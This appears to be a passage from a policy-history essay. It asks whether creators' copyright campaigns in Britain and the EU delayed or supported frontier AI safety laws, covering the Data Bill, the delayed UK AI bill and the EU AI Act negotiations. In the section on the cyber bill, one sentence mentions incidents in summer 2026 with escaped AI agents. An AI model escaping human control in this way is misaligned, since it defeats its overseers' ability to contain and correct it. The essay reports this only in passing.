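Labour won the general election in July 2024, and in December ministers proposed another copyright exception. This time, copyright owners could have reserved their rights, and developers would have had to be more open about what they copied. DLA Piper (2026) describes the plan as an apparent middle ground compared with the 2022 proposal. According to the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, ministers had concluded that the existing law did not give creators enough control or developers enough access, and that it did not provide enough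 transparency.

Ministers offered rights holders the disclosure they had wanted for years, but coupled it with an exception they had already defeated once. Most respondents to the consultation rejected the package. Rights holders' allies in the House of Lords then tried to get the disclosure without the exception.

The Data (Use and Access) Bill, a broad measure on how organisations share and handle data, was already going through Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, led a group of peers who wanted to amend it to make AI developers disclose the works they had used. On 12 May 2025 the Lords backed one version of the amendment by 272 votes to 125. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it.

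Both houses normally have to agree on a bill's text before it becomes law, so this one went back and forth between them several times, a process known as "ping-pong". The peers had some leverage because the government wanted the rest of the bill, but the Lords are unelected and usually give way to the Commons in the end, as they did that June. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) describes the compromise, in which ministers promised an economic assessment of the four consultation options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI. Parliament required the government to address disclosure in writing but imposed no disclosure duty on developers.

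The Act required the report within nine months of Royal Assent, by 18 March 2026, and required it to cover topics including transparency, licensing and enforcement, so ministers could not quietly let the matter drop. They had also begun to retreat. In May 2025, sources close to Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, signalled that the opt-out was no longer his preferred option, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*.

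### The second withdrawal

In early March 2026 the Lords committee urged ministers to rule out an opt-out and make licensing the basis of the law. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their training data than the high-level summaries the EU requires, as Mishcon de Reya reported.

On 18 March the UK government gave the peers part of what they wanted by announcing that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited strong opposition, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. It was not sure that a looser law would bring much AI investment to Britain, or that such investment would greatly benefit the economy. But it did not choose another option or rule out returning to this one.

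Jo Twist, who runs the record labels' trade body BPI, was pleased but told Computer Weekly that she did not want an exception "introduced further down the line". Her caution was reasonable, because Freeman's promise in February 2023 had lasted only 22 months before another government proposed a new exception.

The government agreed that more disclosure would help copyright owners assert their rights, but offered only to develop best practice with industry and monitor developments abroad. It would not intervene in the licensing market for now. It also proposed to end copyright in computer-generated works that have no human author, and to explore new protection for people's voices and faces.

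The clearest delay was to the consultation on digital replicas, which Osborne Clarke had expected in the summer but which still had no date when Caroline Dinenage wrote her House of Commons letter in October. She also asked whether a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would produce its interim report that autumn as planned, and when ministers would publish a review of how creators can control their work online. The letter gives no date for that review, so it is unclear whether it was late.

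Creators have kept asking for the disclosure duty. Phelan's parliamentary petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for developers to list the works they use in enough detail for owners to recognise their own and seek payment. In *Writers and AI*, the Writers' Guild of Great Britain encouraged its members to sign the petition. The government replied on 27 August 2026 by pointing to its review of best practice. The petition had 10,463 signatures while it was still open, about a tenth of the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

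### Blocking a law and making one

By autumn 2026 the coalition had a much better record of stopping changes than of winning them:

| What rights holders wanted | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No exception for mining of any kind (2022) | Stopping a change | Ministers dropped the exception in February 2023 |
| A code with commitments from developers | Agreement with developers | Talks failed by February 2024 |
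| No exception with an opt-out (2024) | Stopping a change | Ministers stopped preferring it in March 2026 but did not rule it out |
| A legal duty to disclose training data | A new law | The Lords voted for it and the Commons refused |
| Better protection against digital replicas | A new law | Ministers had not begun their consultation by mid-October 2026 |

The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "veto players" for the people and institutions whose agreement a change requires. In his theory, policy becomes harder to change when there are more of them or when they disagree more. A new British law generally needs a minister to propose it, other ministers to accept it, a place in the parliamentary timetable, and the approval of both the Commons and the Lords. If a proposal had a 70 per cent chance at each of these five steps, and the chances were independent, it would have only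 a 17 per cent chance of becoming law (0.7⁵). This invented example illustrates why a campaign that can defeat most proposals may still struggle to pass one of its own.

In 2023 rights holders won before the government had introduced a bill. In 2025 they persuaded the Lords to back a disclosure duty on AI companies, but ministers opposed it and had the votes in the Commons to remove it. The culture department could help to block another department's plan but could not make that department impose a new duty on AI companies.

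A coalition also holds together more easily against a proposal than for one. Conway and Fleming could both oppose the 2022 exception without agreeing on performers' rights. A law on disclosure has to specify how much detail developers must give and who may see it, and a law on replicas has to specify whom it protects. Members of the coalition may disagree on these points.

British copyright law already favoured owners, so blocking the exception preserved their legal right to refuse permission. But that right was hard to use unless developers disclosed their sources, and the government expected most training to take place in the countries with the loosest rules. The two victories therefore prevented a loss but did not get most creators paid. They also preserved a bargaining position, which may become stronger if courts or foreign governments later force developers to make those disclosures.

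Inaction is usually a defeat for frontier-risk advocates, because in November 2026 British law still lacked the main safeguards they wanted. Their record on new laws is more fairly compared with creators' efforts to secure a disclosure duty than with creators' record of blocking legislation. Securing a new law is harder than blocking one, and neither side had succeeded in doing so.

### Were frontier-risk groups involved?

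Frontier-risk groups are hard to find in the public record of these disputes. Olney quoted only creative-sector bodies in 2023, and the only other witness at the session where Conway and Fleming testified was a copyright scholar. In 2022 and early 2023, frontier-risk groups probably had little reason to get involved. Few were lobbying the British Parliament, and the exception concerned the price and legality of data more than the danger of the models trained on it.

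By 2025 safety groups had a better reason to support the peers, since a disclosure duty would have set a precedent for making developers open their work to outsiders. But a list of copied works would have done little for safety testing, and the groups may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with ministers whose support they needed for their own legislation. Some could have helped the peers in private, so their absence from the record does not prove that they ignored the dispute.

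The government had planned the data bill for reasons other than AI safety, so the bill did not take parliamentary time that would otherwise have gone to frontier safety. The votes probably mattered more for ministers' next decision, because any AI bill they brought to the Lords would give the same peers another chance to add a disclosure duty.

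## The British frontier AI bill that was promised, widened and delayed

Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them. After the election, ministers decided to cover AI safety and copyright in a single bill, and the Financial Times later reported that the copyright dispute had delayed it to 2027. This is the best British candidate for a case of copyright crowding out frontier-risk legislation. But ministers had already delayed the bill once before they added copyright to it, and they had other reasons to delay it further.

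### A promise without a slot

The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws at the start of a parliamentary session, said on 17 July 2024 that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The list of bills published with it did not include one on AI. Nine days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). The frontier bill therefore had a minister's backing but no confirmed place in the timetable, so copyright could at most have kept it from getting one.

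The bill was supposed to be short. According to the Guardian, it would have required companies to hand over their large language models for testing by the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The leading developers had already accepted state-led testing in principle at Bletchley, so the bill would mostly have turned a voluntary arrangement into a legal duty. It would have affected only a handful of companies, so it had few natural opponents.

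Even so, the bill stalled within months. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it until at least the summer to align with Donald Trump's new administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. They also worried that new rules would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The copyright consultation was open at the time, but the reported reason for the delay was the wish to align with Washington.

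### Safety and copyright in one bill

By early June 2025 the House of Lords had repeatedly tried to add a disclosure duty for AI developers to the government's data bill, and ministers were looking for a way to end the dispute. In his *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* of 6 June, Kyle (2025) announced a cross-party parliamentary working group on AI and copyright and offered to publish the government's report on copyright sooner.

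The Guardian reported the next day that Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" AI bill covering both safety and copyright. It would not be ready before the next King's Speech, expected in May 2026, so the safety rules were at least another year away.

The creators' campaign helped cause this merger, because without the fight over the data bill ministers would have had less need for another bill to settle copyright. But the peers had wanted disclosure rules in the data bill immediately, and ministers refused and chose to attach the issue to AI safety. If the safety bill lost a year as a result, the government's handling of creators' demands was at least as responsible as the demands themselves.

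Combining AI safety and copyright in one bill could delay the safety rules, because the bill can't be ready before its slowest part. If the safety clauses needed six months of work and the copyright clauses fifteen (invented figures), the whole bill would need fifteen. The parliamentary calendar can then lengthen the delay, because a bill that narrowly misses one King's Speech often waits for the next.

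Something like this could have happened in 2026. The copyright report was due by 18 March and the King's Speech was on 13 May. A minister who waited for the report would have had eight weeks to choose a policy, get other departments to agree and have lawyers draft the bill. Still, governments can introduce bills mid-session, and this session had begun in July 2024, so the timetable did not force the government to wait, though it made waiting easy.

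Adding copyright to the bill also gave it more opponents. A few developers might have objected to compulsory testing, but copyright also involved publishers, record labels, technology trade bodies and most of the AI industry, and any proposal would upset some of them. Members of the government disagreed too, as they had in 2022. A safety group content with the testing clauses would have had to wait for others to settle a copyright dispute in which it had no part.

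Wide bills are slow even when they don't cover copyright. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the Lords in June 2026 that he wanted a "relatively short piece of legislation", and cited the Online Safety Act as a warning. That act grew to cover many kinds of online harm. It became law in 2023, and ministers do not expect it to be fully in force until autumn 2027. A "comprehensive" AI bill could have been similarly slow even without musicians' objections.

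Ministers might have avoided the problem by keeping the bill narrow. Peers may only propose amendments that are relevant to a bill's subject, and the data bill was broad enough to allow an amendment on a disclosure duty. An AI bill confined to testing models for dangerous abilities might have kept copyright out, but one that also required developers to report what went into their models would have given peers an obvious opening to raise it. Ministers may therefore have been reluctant to bring any AI bill to the Lords, merged or not. That would also count as crowding out, but no minister is on record as giving it as a reason.

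The merger could also have helped safety groups, since rights holders had votes in the Lords that safety groups lacked. When peers debated the case for an AI bill on 4 June 2026, Lord Black, who chairs the newspaper publishers' trade body, called for legislation to protect both public safety and intellectual property. But his detailed requests all concerned competition and copyright, including rules requiring web crawlers to identify themselves. Such support is most useful once a bill exists, and ministers never published a draft.

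### The unions' draft bill

Allen and Masters's model law for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), published in April 2024, three months before Labour took office, set out rights and duties for AI at work clause by clause. It also competed for the same ministers' attention and the same parliamentary time, and its claim was in one respect stronger because the drafting was largely done.

The government did not take up the TUC's draft. Ministers introduced Labour's main law for workers, the Employment Rights Bill, in October 2024, and it became law in December 2025 without the TUC's scheme for AI. It dealt with older union demands, on matters such as dismissal and union recognition, and took up much time in both houses. If labour issues reduced the time for frontier safety at all, they more likely did so through this bill than through the TUC's draft. But a different department was responsible for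 it, and no public evidence suggests that ministers traded the frontier AI bill for it.

The unions had close ties to the governing party, a finished text and no copyright dispute to delay them, but they still did not get an AI law. Labour's reluctance to legislate on AI therefore extended well beyond frontier models.

Their concerns remained part of the case for a wider law. Lord Holmes, the Conservative who opened the June 2026 debate, began with young people whom AI systems had rejected for jobs without their knowledge, then turned to creators' work "taken" without payment. He wanted a single bill covering every sector, so his proposal, much like Kyle's, would have combined workers' and creators' claims with safety.

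### From one bill to none

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and the plan for a comprehensive bill soon faded. On 17 November a minister told the Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any AI bill, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records. When Kendall appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December, its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether there would be an AI bill. Kendall said she was thinking about separate measures for particular problems, not "a big all-encompassing Bill", which Onwurah said sounded like a no.

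Kendall did not mention copyright in that answer, although she had discussed it a few minutes earlier, when she promised to publish the copyright report on time and said that no country had a perfect solution. She did not tell the committee that the AI bill had to wait for the report, or otherwise connect the two.

Kendall was more willing to legislate to protect children. She said that the Online Safety Act did not cover all AI chatbots and that she would close the gaps, with a new law if necessary. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), citing Politico, reported that ministers hoped to deal with AI harms through the Online Safety Act and were using a crime bill to tackle AI-generated images of child abuse. The AI Security Institute's work would continue. Ministers gave child protection the firmer promise, so it may, along with copyright, have taken frontier safety's place in the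 legislative programme.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the copyright dispute had pushed the AI bill to 2027. This is the most direct evidence that the creators' campaign delayed the frontier-risk agenda, but it is hard to reconcile with what Kendall had said in December. Officials may have kept working on a wide bill that she did not want to discuss in public. Alternatively, people in government may by then have used "the AI bill" to mean mainly a copyright bill. In that case the dispute had changed the bill's focus as well as delaying it, and the testing rules that Labour originally promised may have been dropped earlier for another reason.

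The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, but it included a regulating for growth bill, which would let companies test new products under relaxed rules in what officials call sandboxes.

Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Watson asked why ministers had dropped the 2024 promise for "a weaker approach" (Hansard, 2026). Near the end of the discussion, Harper complained that he had still not heard a reason. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, answered that AI has many uses and existing regulators understand their own sectors, so most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Just before giving this answer, she had said she would not be able to do justice to copyright.

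Lloyd's answer explains the government's general approach better than its change of mind, because AI had just as many uses in July 2024, when the government promised rules for developers. But it was the official reason, given under questioning, and Lloyd did not blame copyright. A minister might prefer not to admit that a dispute with musicians had delayed a safety law, but the dispute would also have been a convenient excuse for a broken promise.

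Four of the 17 peers who spoke before the minister in the debate raised copyright. Others talked about loss of control, dangerous models, weapons, the legal profession and Britain's dependence on foreign technology. The debate did not suggest that copyright had come to dominate Parliament's thinking about an AI bill.

Ministers faced plenty of criticism for having no bill, but those who wanted a law disagreed about what it should do. Lord Tarassenko had drafted a bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent body with its own legal powers, but it did not win a place in the ballot for peers' own bills. Lord Thomas preferred a single regulator, which Harper opposed. Baroness Harding wanted a commission like the one that studied human embryology in the 1980s, but that would have taken years.

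### The rival explanations

Pressure from the United States is the best explanation for the first delay, because it was the reason reported at the time and the timing fits. It could also have contributed to the absence of a bill in May 2026. It became a less convincing explanation for the continued delay in June, when Trump set up a federal process for vetting powerful new models before release. Baroness Alexander told the Lords that the process was compulsory, while Lord Taylor implied that it was voluntary. Either way, a British testing law would now have looked less like defiance of the United States, but the government still did not propose one.

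Ministers' statements most strongly support growth policy as the explanation for the delay. Kendall told MPs that growth was her "No. 1 priority", and the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the government's approach to AI had focused on its benefits for growth, although it had also taken steps to reduce some risks. That conclusion fits the regulating for growth bill. However, Labour had also put growth first in July 2024, when it promised the frontier bill, and Kendall said her priorities were "completely in alignment" with Kyle's. Something else must have persuaded ministers that frontier regulation conflicted with growth. The change of administration in Washington is a good candidate, because it gave AI companies a more welcoming alternative.

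Lobbying by technology companies is plausible but poorly documented. In a House of Commons letter to the AI minister in September 2026, Onwurah said Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. The case shows how close the industry and the government had become, but not that any company asked ministers to drop the bill. Clifford's new job was also too recent to explain decisions made in 2025.

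Ministers could worry about losing access to AI companies' products even without heavy lobbying. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no frontier law at the time, so the figures don't measure how such a law would affect releases, but they help to explain why a minister might be nervous about one.

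The change of technology secretary could well explain the end of the comprehensive bill. Kyle planned the bill, Kendall replaced him in September, and by December she did not want it. But her arrival may only have given the government a convenient moment to drop a plan that was already in trouble.

Keir Starmer was still prime minister at the time of the King's Speech, so Andy Burnham's arrival cannot explain the missing bill. Burnham's team seemed more willing to regulate. At a House of Commons hearing on 8 July 2026, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, cited a Financial Times report that Burnham's advisers were worried about "unfettered tech boosterism". Lloyd was still a minister in the science and technology department when she answered the Lords in June, so the department's abolition also came too late to explain the bill's absence. By early September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,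 was working from the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. The reorganisation may have slowed later work on a bill.

| Possible cause | First delay, by February 2025 | No bill in May 2026 | No bill by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright dispute | No direct evidence | Plausible, from press reports | Weak |
| US pressure | Best-supported cause | Plausible | Weaker after June 2026 |
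| Growth policy | Plausible | Well supported by ministers' statements | Plausible |
| Technology lobbying | Plausible, little evidence | Plausible, little evidence | Plausible, little evidence |
| New technology secretary | Too late | Timing fits well | Plausible |
| New prime minister | Too late | Too late | Possible |
| Abolition of the department | Too late | Too late | Possible |

Almost 22 months passed between the two King's Speeches. Ministers did not introduce the safety bill in the first 11, when it was still separate from copyright. Copyright can therefore explain at most the last 11 months of the delay, and that explanation is most plausible for the six months between the report of the merger and Kendall's answer to Onwurah. Even for those six months, it assumes that ministers would otherwise have gone ahead with the short bill in the summer or autumn of 2025, against the wishes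 of an American administration for which they had already delayed it.

The government's retreat on copyright in March 2026 offers a rough test of whether copyright was holding up the bill. Ministers gave up their preferred option and decided not to legislate on training for the time being, so they no longer needed to delay the safety clauses. If copyright had been the only obstacle, the short bill should have come back. It was not in the King's Speech in May, though eight weeks may have been too little time to revive it, and it had not returned by December. Copyright probably lengthened the delay, but other causes were enough to prolong it.

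### Copyright as a reason not to legislate

Pressure for a frontier law grew during 2026. Watson said in June that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined a campaign by ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful models. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government said a ban was not the right approach. So the bill was not missing because legislators lacked interest.

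At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

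Rights holders had fought to keep that copyright law, and a minister was now using it as a reason not to pass a safety law. The argument is weak. Every leading model that British people use could comply with copyright law and still be dangerous. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, also told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. Developers who train on unlicensed work in Britain risk being sued by its owners, but they can train freely if they buy licences. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion after accepting that there was no evidence it had taken place in Britain.

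Narayan's remark shows that copyright could serve as an excuse for inaction, not that it caused it. He had already told Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### A clause in the cyber bill

In October 2026 the government instead tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was well advanced in Parliament and mainly concerned the defences of essential services. According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. Smith opposed the clause and objected that ministers had added it at the last substantial stage for amendments, and that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine it.

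The clause revived compulsory testing, the main idea of the 2024 plan, but left out copyright. Here coupling saved time, because ministers attached the proposal to a bill that already had a parliamentary slot and dealt with cyber attacks, which were in the news. That summer's incidents with escaped AI agents had made the link easy to explain.

The new powers would probably be narrower than those Labour first promised. According to Smith, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. The original plan would have applied to the most powerful models whoever used them. The clause might not cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own research, which is one reason the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking in November for controls on companies' internal use of AI.

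Burnham set out his position to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees, on 30 November, three days after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He said that the attackers had used AI tools and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to Byrne's transcript, people in the leading AI companies had told him that "intervention is needed". If they meant it, their opposition is becoming a less convincing explanation for the lack of a law, although a company can favour global rules and still dislike a British one.

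Most of Burnham's plans were international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that he wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. At home he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the cyber bill. He also sent the Liaison Committee a two-page letter that day, published as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

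Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a separate AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. He accepted that the cyber bill does not fully deal with the challenges of AI, but gave no timetable for anything else. He hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he acknowledged that governments might need to introduce safeguards before then. If he waits for the summit, a dedicated British law is unlikely before 2028, a year later than the date the Financial Times had attributed to copyright.

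Ministers reportedly gave a similar reason in February 2025, when they also wanted to see what other countries would do. But Burnham wants to persuade other governments to accept safeguards, whereas Starmer's ministers were trying to stay in line with a government that opposed them. Neither reason has an obvious connection to copyright.

### Records that would settle the cause

The public evidence is mostly anonymous briefings and ministers' careful answers. Government papers could show much more. Departments bid for parliamentary time, and a Cabinet committee decides which bills get it. The technology department's bids for 2025 and 2026 would show whether it requested time for the safety bill and, if it withdrew the request, the reason it gave.

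The department's instructions to the government's legal drafters would be even more useful, because they would show how far the safety clauses had got before June 2025. The case for crowding out would be strong if the clauses were nearly finished and officials then put them aside until the copyright report. If officials had written no instructions by then, the bill was not ready and copyright delayed very little. Advice to Kyle from that spring might also show whether anyone proposed two separate bills and why he chose one.

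Staffing records could show whether civil servants working on frontier safety moved to copyright to meet the March 2026 deadline, which would be a less visible kind of crowding out. Notes of meetings with American officials and AI companies would help test the main rival explanations.

Few of these papers are likely to appear soon. Departments usually transfer their records to the National Archives after about 20 years, and freedom of information law lets them withhold policy advice or material that could damage foreign relations, unless the public interest favours release. When Byrne's committee asked about one possible document, Narayan (2026) replied that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the previous week, and enclosed a newspaper article he had published instead. MPs could get further by asking Kyle and Kendall whether the testing clauses were ready when ministers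 decided to add copyright.

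## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains binding rules of the kind that British ministers kept postponing. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with self-regulation, and both creators and AI safety groups objected. This is the most likely European example of one campaign helping the other, although the rules also had determined defenders in the European Parliament.

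### From uses to models

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, contrasts software that screens job applicants, which would face strict rules, with a spam filter, which would not. A model that can write job adverts, computer code and phishing emails has no single use, so its developer could escape the rules altogether.

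The most practical argument for changing this was fairness between companies. Under the original proposal, a European firm that built a recruitment tool on an American model would have had to show that the tool met the law's requirements, but the American developer would not have had to tell the firm how the model worked. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, made this case in a presentation (Zenner, in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*). He wanted extra duties for a few very powerful models, but thought many fears about AI came from television and from hypothetical ideas such as superintelligence. People could therefore support strict rules for the largest models without sharing the frontier-risk agenda's main concern.

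Efforts to regulate general-purpose AI in the EU began before ChatGPT's release. Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, writes that the institute and others pointed out the draft Act's gap on general-purpose AI in August 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired the talks among member governments, suggested treating it separately that November, and France took this further in 2022. By the end of that year the governments had agreed on some duties for developers but left the hard questions to the Commission. MEPs had been debating the subject since the summer.

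Uuk has an interest in showing that the institute was right early, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes a similar sequence, even though it treats talk of existential risk as useful to technology companies. Both accounts agree that ChatGPT made the question much more urgent. In March 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk any system that writes complex text without human oversight. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities, and Parliament moved to a narrower set of duties for foundation models.

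### One article for safety and copyright

On 19 April 2023, while MEPs were still working on those duties, 43 guilds and unions of writers, artists, journalists and performers asked the EU to regulate foundation models before developers could sell them in Europe. They wrote in the Authors' Rights Initiative's *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023) that they shared AI experts' concern about "a loss of control over such systems". They quoted OpenAI's own list of GPT-4's risks, which included the spread of weapons and "risky emergent behaviors".

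This endorsed part of the frontier-risk agenda about a month after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. But the creators' specific demands were for developers to disclose all their training material, prove a legal basis for using it and accept liability for everything their models produced. They also wanted some of the computing to take place in Europe. None of the main demands would have required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

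Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, with a new Article 28b on foundation models. The article would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register their models in an EU database. A later paragraph would have required developers of generative models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyright-protected training data, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Because the article now covered both copyright and safety, anyone who wanted to delete it would have to oppose publishers and musicians as well as people worried about safety.

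Bitkom, the German technology industry's trade body, argued in *AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright* that copyright had entered the debate only in June and did not belong in the Act. Spain, which chaired the governments' talks in the second half of 2023, was at one point sceptical of the disclosure clause, according to a LexisNexis summary.

Many of the companies that objected to the copyright clause also objected to the risk duties. Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show that Microsoft called copyright disclosure "disproportionate and burdensome", while Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. In October Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for the most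 advanced models. The copyright clause therefore probably created fewer new opponents than it would have in a law that developers otherwise accepted.

Technology companies also met with MEPs. MEPs registered 277 meetings about AI between January and mid-October 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. The busiest month was March, when MEPs were discussing duties for general-purpose AI.

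### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

By October the negotiators seemed close to an agreement on tiers, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable. Then France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, objected. In a paper circulated in November, they called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Developers would have published a technical sheet for each model, including its intended uses and the results of studies on bias. The law would have focused on AI systems and their uses, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

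The three governments wanted to protect their own AI industries, especially Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and was its main lobbyist. In 2022, while still in office, he had said he wanted more regulation, even if Europe's rules differed from America's. A year later he said the Act's duties would in effect prohibit European language models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) found that Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and argued that the law should regulate only the uses of a model.

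Larger businesses supported the paper too. The main employers' federations in France and Germany wanted model developers to have only basic transparency duties, according to the campaign Don't Spy EU. Technology associations complained on 27 November that the proposed rules were unclear and took too little account of the technology's complexity (DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023)). MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. The overlap does not prove Microsoft directed the lobbying, since Mistral had obvious reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

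The paper could have stopped the Act from passing. Member governments approve such a law by a qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have almost half the population, so they needed only one more government to block it. On 21 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models. Parliament rejected the paper, and its negotiators had already walked out of one meeting over the three countries' position. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties (Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023)).

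### France against its own creators

French creators had tried to prevent this. On 29 September about 70 cultural bodies wrote to the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne. They included the music rights society SACEM, publishers, film producers and culture unions from three of France's main labour confederations. In the Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles' *AI ACT* (2023), they asked the government to defend Article 28b's paragraph on generative AI instead of rallying other countries against it. They also wanted to strengthen it by requiring developers to give rights holders a detailed list of every work they had used.

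The French government joined the November paper anyway. In Britain the culture department had helped stop another department's plan for a copyright exception, but French creators had to compete with people with direct access to President Macron, including Mistral's representatives, who had been to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Luca Bertuzzi, a reporter who followed the negotiations for Euractiv, said that a company that can shape the French position this way has "the most powerful lobbying you can have" (Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*).

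The split continued after the negotiations. In March 2024 the Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles (2024) thanked the culture minister for a strong commitment to copyright. Two months later the opposition deputy Sophie Blanc passed on a complaint from SACD, a society of dramatic authors, that the economy minister was trying to avoid AI regulation and to weaken copyright (Blanc, in *Protéger le droit d'auteur face à l'intelligence artificielle (IA)*). Creators therefore had a reason to oppose the economy ministry's whole approach to AI, even if they had no view on catastrophic risk.

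### The letters of autumn 2023

European creative-sector letters addressed the duties on model developers as well as copyright. On 26 September, 13 federations of writers, performers, journalists and other creative workers welcomed Parliament's transparency rules for foundation models (European Federation of Journalists, *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act*, 2023). The same 13 wrote again on 23 November, within days of the news about the three countries' paper, to say they were "deeply alarmed" by attempts to replace binding duties with "light touch self-regulation" (European Writers' Council, *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act*, 2023).

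In a separate letter, GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems*, twelve bodies representing employers and rights-owning companies in publishing, recorded music, film production and picture agencies called Parliament's proposal a step in the right direction. They wanted courts to presume that a developer had used a work if it failed to keep proper records. They did not address self-regulation of models in general, so the workers' federations were the clearer allies of safety groups on that issue. This fits the earlier prediction that unions would make better partners for the frontier-risk side than record labels.

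Safety groups responded to the November paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* disputed the argument, made by the paper's supporters, that product law never regulates anything as far upstream as a model. Among other objections, it noted that companies such as OpenAI charge customers for access to their models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* pointed out that the November paper would regulate small businesses using AI while letting a handful of very large developers regulate themselves. It also cited the frontier models that governments had just discussed at Bletchley Park.

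Other researchers defended rules on general-purpose models for reasons closer to the creators' own. On 26 November Atomium-EISMD (2023), a group concerned with science and democracy, sent the three leaders a letter in which experts warned about citizens' rights and the future of European innovation. Mozilla Foundation's policy brief *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* opposed exempting the original developers of general-purpose AI, and 57 people and organisations supported this position. Its lead authors included Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru, prominent researchers on AI's present harms. Hanna had accused companies of using existential risk to misdirect regulators, but wanted duties on the same developers.

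The two sides defended the same part of the law at the same time, but in the public record they look more like separate campaigns with a common opponent than an alliance. No safety group signed any of the four creative-sector letters from that autumn, and the creators did not ask for tests of dangerous capabilities. The timing does not suggest coordination either, because everyone was reacting to the same leaked paper before the same deadline. Private contacts could still have gone unnoticed.

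### What the Act requires

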